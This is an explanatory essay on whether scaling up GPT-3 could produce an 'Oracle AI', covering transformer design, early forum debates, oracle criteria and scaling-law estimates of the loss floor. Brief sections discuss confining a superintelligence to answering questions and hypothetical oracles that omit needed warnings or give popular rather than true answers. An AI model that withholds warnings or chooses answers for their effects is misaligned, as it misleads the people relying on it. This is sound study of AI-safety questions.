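# Whether scaling up GPT-3 could produce an oracle, and which limits of its architecture stand in the way

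## GPT-3 and the question it raised

GPT-3 is a large language model, a neural network that continues whatever text a user gives it. The American company OpenAI presented it in May 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann et al., 2020) reported that it had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a network, ten times as many as any comparable earlier language model. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next piece of a text, but it could also translate, answer trivia questions and do arithmetic with three-digit numbers. Across GPT-3 and seven smaller versions of the same design, performance on most of these tasks improved fairly smoothly with size. Readers asked what a much larger version would do.

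On 29 July 2020, the user hippke posted *Predictions for GPT-N* on LessWrong, a web forum with a long-standing interest in the risks of AI. The post mentions "some discussion whether growing the model would transform it into an Oracle AI", meaning a system that only answers questions, and answers them better than people can. After looking at how GPT-3's benchmark scores changed with model size, hippke judged that about half of the tested skills would gain little from further growth, and thought that even a far larger model would probably not be enough to produce an oracle.

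One commenter replied that surely nobody expected an unchanged GPT-3 to become an oracle, since the paper discusses clear limitations, especially the lack of bidirectionality. But the commenter added that building an oracle did not seem to require a major breakthrough.

That reply contains two independent claims. The first is that GPT-3's design, if left unchanged, would fall short at any size, and the second is that the missing parts are modest. Both depend on what "unchanged" covers, and therefore on how the design works.

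### Predicting the next token

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, GPT-3 assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary as the possible next one. In training, the text itself supplies the right answer, because the next token is already on the page. The loss measures how far the prediction missed. For a text of N tokens it is

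loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(token t | tokens 1 to t−1)

The loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the text. The loss on a single token is 0.69 nats if the model gave it a probability of one half, about 3.0 if the probability was one in twenty, and zero if the probability was one. After each batch of text, the training procedure shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The method can use text on the scale of the internet because nobody has to label it.

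To write, the model picks a token according to the probabilities it has predicted, adds it to the text, and predicts again from the longer text. Engineers call such a model autoregressive.

GPT-3 is a transformer, a neural network design from 2017. It keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each token in the text and revises these vectors layer by layer. Attention lets one token influence another. For each position, the network compares its vector with those at other positions, turns the strength of each match into a weight, and mixes in information from the other positions in proportion to the weights. For example, a pronoun can pick up information from the noun it stands for.

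GPT-type transformers restrict attention with a causal mask, which sets the weights on all later positions to zero, so a token's vector can depend only on that token and earlier ones. In the sentence "The bank was steep and muddy," the network can use only "The" and "bank" to compute its vector for "bank". The word "steep" shows that the sentence is about a river and not a lender, but it comes later, so no layer can use it to revise the vector for "bank". The network can still use "bank" when it computes the vector for "steep".

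The rule exists for training. The network predicts the next token at every position in a passage at once, so a single pass provides one training example per token. Without the mask, the network could copy each answer from the token to the right and would not learn to predict it. The commenter stressed the absence of bidirectionality, which is access to text on both sides of a position, either when a model reads or when it learns to predict.

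### The GPT-3 recipe

Brown and colleagues describe GPT-3 as having the same architecture as GPT-2, its 2019 predecessor with 1.5 billion parameters, except that layers with full attention alternate with layers that attend mainly to nearby tokens. The largest GPT-3 model has 96 layers and represents each token by 12,288 numbers. Its context window, the most text it can take in at a time, is 2,048 tokens. Anything earlier than that has no effect on the next prediction.

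OpenAI trained GPT-3 in eight sizes, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, each on 300 billion tokens. The amount of text was constant and the design nearly so, so the series also tests the effect of size, and hippke's extrapolation relies on it. However, the series has only eight points over three orders of magnitude.

Most of the training text came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, which OpenAI filtered from 45 terabytes down to 570 gigabytes. The rest came from pages that web users had linked to, two collections of books, and the English Wikipedia. OpenAI sampled more heavily, relative to their size, from the sources it thought were better, so training went through the whole of Wikipedia about 3.4 times but covered less than half of the filtered web archive.

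The novelty of the paper lay in the testing. Until then the usual way to make a language model perform a task was fine-tuning: further training on thousands of labelled examples, which alters the parameters. Brown and colleagues left the parameters alone and put the task into the text. They used three settings:

- In zero-shot testing, the model sees an instruction in plain language and no example.
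- In one-shot testing, it sees a single worked example as well.
- In few-shot testing, it sees as many worked examples as the window will hold, typically 10 to 100, followed by an unsolved case.

A few-shot prompt on geography, for instance, might give the capitals of Norway, Peru and Japan and then name Kenya with the answer left blank. The model continues this prompt as it would any other text, and the most likely continuation is "Nairobi". For multiple-choice questions, the experimenters compute the probability the model assigns to each option and count the most probable one as its choice, so the model doesn't have to generate any text.

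The examples made a large difference on some tests. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% with no example, 68.0% with one and 71.2% with many. The last score beat every fine-tuned system that also had to answer without looking anything up. On Natural Questions, which tests finer details of Wikipedia, the corresponding scores were 14.6%, 23.0% and 29.9%, while the best such fine-tuned system scored 36.6%. The Natural Questions results are less encouraging for anyone hoping for an oracle, because the model still missed about seven questions in ten even with 175 billion parameters and dozens of examples.

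Examples in the prompt raise GPT-3's scores, but Brown and colleagues leave open whether the model learns a new task from them or recognises one from its training. They suspect that the answer varies by task. GPT-3 may learn from the prompt how to unscramble the letters of a word, but its ability to translate must come from the training text.

### What counts as scaling it up

In the strict sense, GPT-3-style scaling means increasing the parameters, data and compute of an autoregressive transformer trained only on next-token prediction, while changing nothing else. Compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used in training. This definition includes adding layers, widening vectors, and training on more text or for longer. It also includes using better prompts, because they don't change the model.

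Several familiar improvements do not count as scaling up. Training on human feedback replaces the objective of predicting text with that of producing answers people prefer. Reinforcement learning on problems with checkable solutions also replaces the objective, because it rewards correct solutions. A search engine or a calculator gives the model information and operations that its parameters do not hold. Images add a different kind of data. Removing the causal mask, or filling in text in an order other than left to right, changes the architecture. A longer context window is a borderline case because it keeps the same objective and mask but changes the design as well as the size.

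The definition has to be strict because OpenAI kept the GPT name while changing how it trained the models, so a success by GPT-5 does not by itself show that a larger GPT-3 would have succeeded. A loose definition would also remove the dispute between hippke and the commenter, who agreed about the unchanged model and wondered how much would have to be added to it.

Brown and colleagues did not present the recipe as complete, and their paper includes a section on its limitations. Over long passages, GPT-3 repeats itself, loses coherence and contradicts itself. It has trouble with everyday physics, such as whether cheese melts in a fridge, and does little better than chance at some tasks that require comparing two sentences. The experiments include no bidirectional architecture. The training objective gives every token equal weight, regardless of importance, and rewards prediction, whereas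 a useful assistant would need to pursue goals. Training included no video or interaction with the physical world. The model needs far more text than a person sees in a lifetime, and it is expensive to run. Its decisions are hard to interpret, its confidence does not reliably match its accuracy on unfamiliar input, and it keeps the biases of its training data.

The commenter picked bidirectionality out of this list, but Brown and colleagues call a different item more fundamental, the limits of the prediction objective. They write that these limits would also affect a bidirectional model. They expect that "scaling pure self-supervised prediction is likely to hit limits" and that developers will have to add a different approach. So in the paper that gave rise to the idea, OpenAI's own researchers doubted the strict version of it.

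### The first positions

The commenter's claim that nobody expected an oracle from an unchanged GPT-3 was nearly right, but there were exceptions. Under another LessWrong post on the paper, one reader called GPT-3 a "proto-AGI" (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of human mental abilities) and thought that more parameters alone would enable it to do complex algebra. A second reader there saw about a 10% chance that merely scaling up existing architectures would lead to AGI. *How I'm thinking about GPT-N*, a later sceptical post, quotes a "strong scaling hypothesis" that enlarging one specific architecture, possibly an existing one, would be enough to reach superhuman abilities.

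Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist and the best-known enthusiast, held a more careful view. He discussed the paper in his newsletter *May 2020 News* (2020) and developed that discussion into the essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which he has revised since. The hypothesis is that intelligence consists of simple neural units and simple learning algorithms applied to varied experience at a very large scale. If so, researchers do not need to design reasoning or quick learning into a network, because these appear when the network, the data and the compute are large enough. Gwern's main evidence was few-shot learning, which nobody had built into GPT-3. He admitted some surprise, because earlier large models had led him to expect diminishing returns from around 100 billion parameters, and GPT-3 passed that point with no visible change in the trend.

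Gwern called GPT-3 an obsolete architecture from early 2018, trained in the crudest way possible, by one-directional prediction of text alone, but added that the scaling curves "still are not bending". He found these defects encouraging, because if such a poor design did this well, a better one would do better still. He did not see the compute required as a barrier either. By his figures, the training run took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, or about 3 × 10²³ operations, only twice the estimate for AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from 2017. He thought models with trillions of parameters were both feasible and useful. But when asked whether GPT was part of AGI, he answered that it was a big part and not the whole picture, which puts him closer to the commenter's second claim than to a belief in the unchanged model.

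Few people shared his excitement at first. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, written two years later, Gwern recalls that the paper came out to "no fanfare and much scoffing". He cites as typical *GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper*, a post by nostalgebraist (2020), a blogger with practical experience of machine learning and a keen user of GPT-2, who called GPT-3 "just a bigger GPT-2". In the comments, nostalgebraist distinguished the loss, which fell smoothly and predictably with size, from the few-shot scores, which on many individual tasks had nearly levelled off by 175 billion parameters or were too noisy to show any trend. Other readers saw sudden jumps at the largest sizes in the same graphs, and took these as a sign that tasks that looked hopeless might yet be solved.

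A year later, nostalgebraist (2021) examined the enthusiasts' case more patiently in *larger language models may disappoint you*, which reconstructs it in four steps. First, more compute and data will keep lowering the loss. Second, the loss might fall all the way to the randomness inherent in text, where no pattern remains to be learned. Third, a model that had learned every pattern would have a large share of all human abilities, since predicting a mathematics textbook perfectly requires knowing the mathematics. Fourth, each feasible reduction in loss makes a model noticeably more intelligent.

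He accepted the first three steps of the argument but doubted the fourth, in a draft he published with a warning that he no longer stood by all of it. The first three steps are compatible with almost any timetable. The enthusiasts are right to be excited if a tenfold increase in scale produces a clear gain in intelligence. If that gain takes a hundred successive tenfold increases, the argument is still sound but has no practical consequence.

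Gwern's evidence for a fast rate was the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3. nostalgebraist thought few-shot scores measured that step poorly, because a larger model is better both at the task and at guessing from the prompt which task is intended, and the score mixes the two. He also pointed out that on most of the paper's tasks GPT-3 did about as well as a fine-tuned BERT-Large, a bidirectional transformer some 500 times smaller. He concluded that either the few-shot tests had missed most of what GPT-3 could do or the additional size had helped very little.

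## What would count as an oracle

Neither hippke nor the commenter defined "Oracle AI". They took the term from an older literature on the risks of AI, which proposed oracles as a way to make very powerful machines safer. LessWrong's wiki entry *Oracle AI* credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In an early mailing-list message, *Re: Passive AI*, Bostrom suggested that a wise user could ask "the Oracle" questions that would make later steps in AI safer.

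Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom devoted a paper to the idea, *Thinking inside the box* (2012), which defines an Oracle AI as one that "does not act in the world except by answering questions". They saw no strong reason why AI should stop at the human level, and feared that a superintelligent system with flawed goals would have great power over the future. Restricting it to answering questions was one way to limit that power, though they found even this hard to do safely. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) keeps essentially the same definition. *Superintelligence 15*, an online reading group's guide to the relevant chapter, shortens it to "an AI that does nothing but answer questions".

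Neither definition requires the answers to be right. Both come from researchers who assumed superhuman ability and asked how to confine it. GPT-3 was already limited to producing text, and its readers wanted to know how capable it might become. A definition that suits their question has to specify the ability that the earlier researchers assumed.

The word also has an older technical meaning, as a reader of Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety, pointed out. In the theory of computation, an oracle is a black box that instantly solves a given problem, even if no computer program could solve it. Theorists stipulate that its answers are correct, which nobody can do for an AI system.

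### Oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools

Bostrom distinguishes an oracle from three other kinds of AI. A genie carries out a command and then waits for the next one. A sovereign acts on its own, possibly in pursuit of long-term goals. A tool is a system not designed to pursue goals, such as a route planner that ranks routes and displays the best. If a city wanted less traffic, an oracle would describe a plan, a genie would retime the traffic lights and then wait for another command, and a sovereign would keep managing the roads without further orders.

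A system can be both an oracle and a tool, because "oracle" describes what a system outputs and "tool" describes whether it has goals. Bostrom allows for an oracle without goals and for one that is a rational agent whose only available action is to answer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, doubted that an oracle could work without goals. In a passage that *Superintelligence 15* reprints, he argues that the machine must plan how to acquire knowledge, pick a good answer out of all possible responses, and improve its own code until it is highly intelligent. He thought only a system that was in some sense aiming could hit such small targets. The argument is weaker against GPT-3, because the optimization happened during training and the finished network neither plans research nor rewrites itself. It would be stronger against an oracle that had to discover things nobody knows.

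Answering is also harder to separate from acting than it looks. Bostrom thinks each type could more or less emulate the others, since people can ask an oracle for blueprints and build the machine themselves. In *Dreams of Friendliness*, Yudkowsky asks whether an oracle would consider the consequences of its answers and care about them as the questioner does. If not, it might give a correct answer but omit a warning the questioner needed.

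### Six criteria

The notion of an oracle that GPT-3's readers had in mind combines six properties, and a system can have some without the others.

- Breadth: the system answers questions in any field. Bostrom's example of a narrow oracle is a pocket calculator, which is superhuman at arithmetic and useless for anything else.
- Accuracy: its answers are right more often than those of the best people in the field concerned. Where no person knows the answer, testers can use questions whose answers are hard to find but easy to check, such as the factors of a very large number, or forecasts that they can score later.
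- Reliability: a user can depend on the answer to each single question, however the user words it. Testers can look for this by rephrasing questions and by examining the system's worst subjects separately from its average.
- Calibration: the system's stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of all the answers to which it attaches a confidence of 80%, about 80% are correct.
- Candour: the system reports what it holds true. For a language model, "holds true" can mean that the network contains the information and uses it consistently in other answers.
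- Answering only: the system has no effect on the world except through what people do with its answers.

Accuracy is an average, so two systems can be equally accurate without being equally reliable. Imagine two systems that are both right 95% of the time. An erratic system has a one in twenty chance of getting any question wrong on each attempt, at random. A system with a blind spot gets every question about drug interactions wrong, which is a twentieth of all questions, and gets the rest right. A user can improve the erratic system by asking three times and taking the majority answer, which is right with probability 0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05, or about 99.3%. Repetition doesn't help with the blind spot, so a doctor who asks that system about drug interactions will get a wrong answer every time, and couldn't predict this from its overall score of 95%.

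Restricting an oracle to answering questions also requires some care, because an answer can change the fact it describes. Suppose an oracle publicly puts the risk of a bank failing at p, and let U(p) be the real risk once the forecast is public. The forecast is accurate only if U(p) = p. If a high forecast would start a run on the bank and a low one would calm depositors, both could be accurate, and the oracle's choice between them would determine whether the bank fails. If instead a high forecast would prompt a government rescue and a low one would lead everyone to neglect the danger, so that U(p) is 1 when p is below one half and 0 otherwise, no public forecast would be accurate.

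So no oracle could answer every question or avoid all influence. A reasonable criterion is that the system chooses its answers because they are true, and never for their effects.

### Search engines, simulators and agents

A traditional search engine covers many subjects and takes no actions, but it only returns documents that people have written and leaves the user to judge which are right. It can't supply an answer that nobody has published, so it can't surpass the best people. One reader in the discussion of *Superintelligence 15* nevertheless listed Google's search engine among the oracles that already exist.

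GPT-3 raises a different difficulty because it produces the answer itself but did not learn to produce true ones. Conjecture's *Simulators* (2022), an essay by the pseudonymous researcher janus, describes GPT-type models as simulators, meaning rules for continuing a situation. The same model can continue the words of an expert or a fool, just as the same laws of physics govern a rock and a person. On this view, the network produces the characters in the text but is not any of them.

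For a question q and a possible answer a, the difference comes down to two probabilities:

- a simulator estimates P(a comes next | q), the probability that the text continues with a;
- an oracle needs P(a is true | q), the probability that a is correct.

An oracle and a simulator favour the same answer when the people likely to have written the text would have been right. When those people would have been wrong, a better simulator reproduces their error more faithfully. A simulator may also not answer a question at all, and instead write more questions, as in an exam paper, or continue a story in which somebody asked the question.

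A user can still get answers from a simulator by writing a prompt whose natural continuation is an accurate answer, such as a few-shot prompt. But janus points out that a given prompt may not draw out the best answer the model could give. A wrong answer may therefore result from a lack of knowledge or a poor prompt.

The same essay explains why a simulator is not an agent, meaning a system that chooses its actions for their consequences. During training, GPT-3 predicted text that people had already written. Its predictions never changed what it read next, so the training never rewarded it for steering events. But given a story about a smuggler, it can write out the smuggler's plans, and a program that carried out those plans would behave much like an agent. So whether a language model only answers questions depends partly on what people connect it to.

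### Three hard cases

A model could answer 95% of questions correctly in every field without ever marking an answer as uncertain. It might be more accurate than any human expert, but its calibration would depend on how users interpret the unmarked answers. If they treat every answer as certain, the model is overconfident by five percentage points. If they learn to treat every answer as 95% likely to be right, the model is perfectly calibrated, but they still cannot tell which answers to doubt. The definition of calibration must therefore also require that confidence vary with the question, high where the model is right and low where it tends to be wrong.

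Suppose a model makes 50 mistakes in 1,000 answers and doesn't mark any answers as doubtful. A user who needs every answer to be right has to check all 1,000. Another model with the same accuracy marks 100 of its answers as doubtful, and 45 of its 50 mistakes are among them. The other 900 answers are 99.4% right, with only five mistakes, so the user can concentrate on checking the 100 doubtful ones. Both models would get the same score on an ordinary test, but the first fails as an oracle, though it would still be useful for problems whose solutions are easy to check.

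A second model has the right information but gives the popular answer. Asked whether lightning ever strikes the same place twice, it answers no, because people often say so. But when a user asks it to explain how tall buildings attract lightning, it correctly describes repeated strikes on the same tower. The model has enough knowledge but fails on candour. More knowledge would not fix this, because the popular answer may be the more likely continuation of the question, and the failure could persist even if the loss fell a lot.

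A better prompt might fix this, and GPT-3-style scaling allows better prompts. But the prompt would have to work on questions whose answers the user does not know. If users can recognise a good prompt only by checking its answers, they are supplying the judgement they wanted from the oracle.

The last case is a model that answers only by running tools, such as a calculator, a search engine and short programs. It counts as an oracle as long as its tools only read and compute. A calculation in a sealed environment changes nothing outside it and is part of working out the answer, much like a person's notes. Running a program that sends emails or alters files on other people's computers is an action, even if its only purpose is to find the answer. The model's success would not settle whether scaling up GPT-3 could produce an oracle, because GPT-3-style scaling does not include adding tools.

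### Why perfect benchmark scores would not be enough

People discussing GPT-3 argued mostly from its scores on standard tests. In the comments on *Predictions for GPT-N*, the commenter who had raised bidirectionality pointed out that accuracy must eventually level off because it cannot exceed 100%. Someone replied by asking whether the tests could measure superhuman performance or stopped at 100%.

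*Extrapolating GPT-N performance* (Finnveden, 2020) finds that none of the benchmarks used to test GPT-3 stretches the limits of human ability, so no score on them could be direct evidence of superhuman performance. The question-answering tests mostly check whether the model has memorised facts and can produce them when asked clearly. In the reading tests, the model answers questions about a paragraph. In others, it finishes a passage or works out which word a pronoun refers to. The rest include translation, unscrambling letters and simple arithmetic. An educated adult with an encyclopedia and enough time could do most of these tasks.

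Some of the tests are hard for machines but not especially hard for people. Researchers often keep only the questions that an existing language model got wrong. The most extreme case is ANLI, which tests whether a statement is consistent with a description. Over three rounds, people wrote questions to fool a model that had trained on the questions from earlier rounds. GPT-3 did badly on it. If a later model did well, that would be real progress, but towards ordinary human understanding.

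High scores can also come from shortcuts, and Finnveden notes that machines often solve a benchmark unexpectedly fast by picking up statistical regularities its designers had missed. He would not have been much impressed by a model that matched people on one benchmark after special training. He would have been considerably more impressed by a single model that matched them on nearly all benchmarks from at most 100 examples each, because so few examples leave less room for shortcuts. His best guess was that even this model would be much worse than people at many important tasks. Its scores would give little direct evidence of whether it could plan over long periods or come up with new scientific ideas, and an oracle that could not come up with new ideas would be of little use to a research scientist.

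For translation, the scores may instead understate a system's ability. The usual measure, BLEU, compares the wording of a translation with that of a reference translation. Another reader of *Predictions for GPT-N* described GPT-3 translating Chinese poetry and adding notes on historical events and on the literal and contextual meanings of words. This is one user's impression, so it is weak evidence of quality. But BLEU, like any test that scores agreement with human answers, cannot reward a system for improving on those answers. It gives no credit for such notes, and it can lower a translation's score for using better words than the reference.

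### The weaker word

People usually call a system "oracle-like" if it has broad knowledge, is on average about as accurate as a competent specialist in most fields, and answers when asked, which a simulator does only with the right prompt. This is a weaker standard than being an oracle, because the system need not outperform the best people, be reliable on every question, be calibrated or candid, or have answering as its only function. The model that was right 95% of the time without ever admitting doubt would be oracle-like. GPT-3 had the breadth but, judging by its Natural Questions scores, not yet the accuracy.

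## How far the prediction error can fall

The case for a much larger GPT-3 began with its loss, which even the sceptical nostalgebraist expected to keep falling with scale. Researchers estimate how far it can fall, and how much compute and text that would take, by training models of many sizes and fitting a formula, called a scaling law, to their losses.

### Power laws without a floor

OpenAI published an influential set of scaling laws four months before GPT-3. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained transformers with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens of web text. The loss depended strongly on the number of parameters N, the number of tokens D and the compute C, and very little on the shape of the network, such as its depth for a given width. When only one of the three quantities held a model back, the loss L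 followed a power law:

- L = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076 if parameters were the bottleneck;
- L = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095 if data were the bottleneck;
- L = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050 if compute was the bottleneck and the experimenters divided it well between model size and data.

Here C is in petaflop/s-days.

Under a power law, multiplying the input by a fixed factor always multiplies the loss by a fixed factor. Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 2^−0.076, or 0.95. Using ten times the compute multiplies it by 0.89, which would lower a loss of 3 nats to 2.67. The tenth tenfold increase would lower the loss by only about 0.12 nats and take a billion times as much compute as the first.

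Kaplan and colleagues saw no departure from these trends at the largest scales they tested, but they acknowledged that the trends must eventually level off. With unlimited parameters, the formulas give a loss of zero, which would mean predicting every token of every text with certainty. Even the best possible predictor couldn't do this, because natural language has some inherent unpredictability, called entropy.

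### Entropy and the irreducible loss

A text that records the tosses of a fair coin shows what entropy does to the loss. The best possible model gives "heads" and "tails" a probability of one half each, and its loss is 0.69 nats per toss. A model that always gives "heads" a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 1.20 nats. Of this, 0.69 comes from the coin and 0.51 from the model's mistake. The same split applies to any text:

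loss = entropy of the text + divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones

*Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) gives an exact identity: the expected prediction error, measured as cross-entropy, equals the entropy of the text plus the divergence of the model's probabilities from the true ones. The divergence is never negative, and is zero only if the two sets of probabilities match. Scaling can reduce the divergence but has no effect on the entropy. For example, the model cannot learn which colour an unknown writer named after the words "My favourite colour is", however much it is trained.

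Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling*, put this split into the scaling law itself:

L = L∞ + (x₀ / x)^α

Here x is the number of parameters or the amount of compute, and x₀ and α are fitted constants. The constant L∞ is the irreducible loss, and the remaining term is the reducible loss. The formula closely matched the results for images, video and computer-generated mathematics problems. Henighan and colleagues interpret L∞ as an estimate of the entropy of the data, on the assumption that an infinitely large transformer with unlimited data could match the true probabilities exactly.

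However, they did not fit a floor for language. They reused GPT-3's results, which a plain power law in compute fit adequately, and wrote that even the largest language models did not yet allow a meaningful estimate of the entropy of natural language. So when GPT-3 came out, nobody could tell from its losses how much further they could fall.

### The Chinchilla formula

The best-known estimate of the floor came two years later from the AI company DeepMind. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters, on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They wanted to know how best to divide a given amount of compute between model size and data, and one of their three methods was to fit a single formula to all the final losses:

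L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

They take the first term to be the entropy of natural text. The second is the penalty for having only N parameters, and the third is the penalty for training on only D tokens, each seen once. Because the terms are added together, more parameters cannot make up for a lack of data.

This led to different advice on how to scale. Given ten times the compute, Kaplan and colleagues would have made the model 5.5 times larger and used 1.8 times as much data, while Hoffmann and colleagues would have multiplied both by about 3.2. Hoffmann's team attributes part of the disagreement to the learning-rate schedule, which makes the adjustments to the model smaller as training proceeds. Kaplan's team had used one schedule length for all its runs. A run judged before its schedule ended had a higher loss than a run planned to stop at that point, so training on less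 text looked less effective than it was. *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) points out that Kaplan's team, unlike Hoffmann's, also left the embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, out of its parameter count.

DeepMind tested its advice by training Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as training Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla outperformed Gopher and GPT-3 on a wide range of tasks. By one of the team's estimates, a model of GPT-3's size should be trained on 4.3 trillion tokens, about fourteen times as many as OpenAI had used.

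The table uses the formula to show how this shortage would affect a larger GPT-3. It covers GPT-3 at its actual size, a ten-trillion-parameter version trained on the same data, and a version of that size trained on more data.

| Parameters | Tokens | Parameter term | Data term | Loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 175 billion | 300 billion | 0.061 | 0.251 | 2.00 |
| 10 trillion | 300 billion | 0.015 | 0.251 | 1.96 |
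| 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 0.015 | 0.041 | 1.75 |

Making the model 57 times larger lowers the loss by less than 0.05 nats. Even with unlimited parameters, the loss would be 1.94, because the part that depends on the amount of training data would not change. Training the larger model on 200 trillion tokens lowers the loss by another 0.21 nats. Training takes roughly 6 × N × D operations, where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens, so this run would need about 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, some 38,000 times as much as GPT-3.

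These figures illustrate the formula and are not measurements of GPT-3. DeepMind fitted the formula to MassiveText, its own collection of text, split with its own tokenizer. OpenAI measured GPT-3 on other text, and the power law that Henighan and colleagues report for it gives a loss of about 1.73 at GPT-3's compute. A loss on one body of text is weak evidence about the floor for another, so the 0.04-nat gap between that loss and the formula's floor doesn't show how close GPT-3 was to its own floor.

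The last row is also a long extrapolation, to a model about 600 times larger than any used in the fit. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) finds that the Chinchilla formula predicts losses less accurately the further it extrapolates in compute. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, treats any scaling law as a description of only the range in which it was measured.

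### Whether the floor belongs to the text

DeepMind's floor of 1.69 nats per token is compatible with the figure of about 0.7 bits per character that Gwern gave for human performance at predicting text in *The Scaling Hypothesis*. Some readers were surprised that the floor was so high, but the two figures are in different units. A nat is 1.44 bits, so 1.69 nats is 2.44 bits. The web text in Kaplan and colleagues' experiments had 4.3 characters per token, and at that ratio DeepMind's floor is 0.57 bits per character. At 3.5 characters per token it would be 0.70. The human figure is not itself a floor, since people are not perfect predictors and a model could do better.

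A more serious doubt is whether the formula was fitted correctly. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Epoch AI tried to replicate the fit, using 240 of the data points, which they recovered from the colours in a published graph. They got a floor of 1.82, with a standard error of 0.03. Hoffmann and colleagues confirmed that the original fitting program had stopped before it reached the best values. Rounding the exponents for publication had made the formula even less accurate.

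With the new fit, the three losses in the table become 2.01, 1.96 and 1.84. The losses for GPT-3 and for the model with only more parameters are nearly the same under both fits, so the conclusion that adding parameters alone helps little still holds. The fits differ more on the largest run, where the original formula gives a loss below the new floor. Correcting the fitting error raised the floor by 0.13 nats, more than twice the original gap of 0.06 nats between the largest run and the floor.

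The choice of formula matters even more. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) fits the losses of six models from Pythia, a series trained on the same text at different sizes. Adding a floor to the formula changes the exponent by nearly a factor of two and reduces the mean squared error almost tenfold. This is good evidence that the curve bends, and it suggests that the 2020 laws, which had no floor, had the wrong slope. But it doesn't show how low the floor is. *Scaling Laws for Code* (2025) fits another formula, Farseer, to models trained on programs and gets a floor near zero, while the Chinchilla formula gives a much higher one.

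*Scaling Laws for Code* defends the low floor on prediction error by pointing out that a long enough passage occurs only once in any finite collection of text, so its continuation is fixed. But a model could exploit this only by memorising the collection. Memorised continuations don't help when a user asks a question nobody has asked before, so reaching zero error this way would not produce an oracle.

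The floor also depends on how much of the text a model sees. Additional context can never raise the entropy of the next token, as *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes, and it may lower it. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) measured the effect with four language models. On ordinary web pages, the loss per character kept falling up to about 10,000 characters of context, while on poetry it seemed to level off. As the context grew, the models became almost certain about a larger share of tokens. GPT-3's window of 2,048 tokens holds roughly 9,000 characters, so a longer window might lower its floor on the same text.

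The floor also depends on the text. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) fits a version of the Chinchilla formula to C4, a public collection of web pages, and gets a floor of about 1.87. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) uses publicly released models to estimate a working floor of 0.593 bits per byte, a byte being about one character of English. The best model it compares, Kimi-K2-Base from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, reached 0.638. The floor is only 7% lower, but it is an extrapolation, and both figures come from contexts of 512 bytes, about a hundred words.

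Prediction error therefore has a real lower limit for any given body of text and length of context, because writers make choices that nobody could predict. The number 1.69 is a rather poor estimate of that limit for one collection of text. It is not evidence of a barrier in the architecture, because the fitted curve would look the same with or without one. A transformer that could never match the true probabilities would also level off, but at a loss higher than the entropy.

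### What a small difference in loss can hide

Under both versions of the Chinchilla formula, the largest run in the table would remove more than four-fifths of GPT-3's reducible loss, but the remaining loss could still contain most of what an oracle needs.

Gwern argues in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that a model learns the common patterns first. Letter frequencies, spelling and stock phrases appear in every line of text, so learning them lowers the loss quickly. Later improvements come from learning rarer patterns. In a sentence about a woman named Janelle eating ice cream, picking "he" or "she" at random raises the loss by less than 0.02 bits per character compared with always picking correctly, although any reader would notice the error. Forgetting that a character died ten sentences earlier raises the loss by far less still. On this view, reasoning and knowledge of the world affect the last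 small fraction of the loss.

A model can learn a rare skill with almost no change in its average loss. Suppose that one token in a million depends on the skill, and that a larger model raises the probability of the right token from 1% to 99%. Its loss on that token falls by ln 99, or 4.6 nats, but its average loss falls by only 0.0000046 nats per token, several thousand times less than the standard error of Epoch's floor. A model could also lower its loss by 0.05 nats by better predicting web addresses and legal boilerplate, without getting any better at answering questions.

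Averages hide differences between models in the same way. Three of the four models that Scheibner and colleagues compared had almost the same loss after a thousand characters, but all four differed noticeably within the first hundred. Some had evidently learned local spelling and grammar less well than others.

Henighan and colleagues found some evidence that the last small reductions in loss are valuable. They took models that had learned to generate images and retrained them to classify photographs. Larger models kept getting better at this, following a smooth power law, even at sizes where the generative loss had nearly stopped falling. Classifying photographs is very different from answering hard questions, however, and another of their experiments is less encouraging. Larger models did better on mathematics problems harder than those in training, but only to the extent that they did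 better on the training problems.

Kaplan and colleagues suggest measuring how far a model's loss is above the floor, because a small reduction in that distance might represent a large gain in quality. Adding random tokens to every passage would raise the loss by a constant amount without making the model less able. Measuring the distance requires an accurate floor, but estimates for the same data differ by 0.13 nats. Even an exact distance would not show which skills a model still lacked. Kaplan and colleagues compare the loss to economic growth, which can be smooth without showing which inventions produced it.

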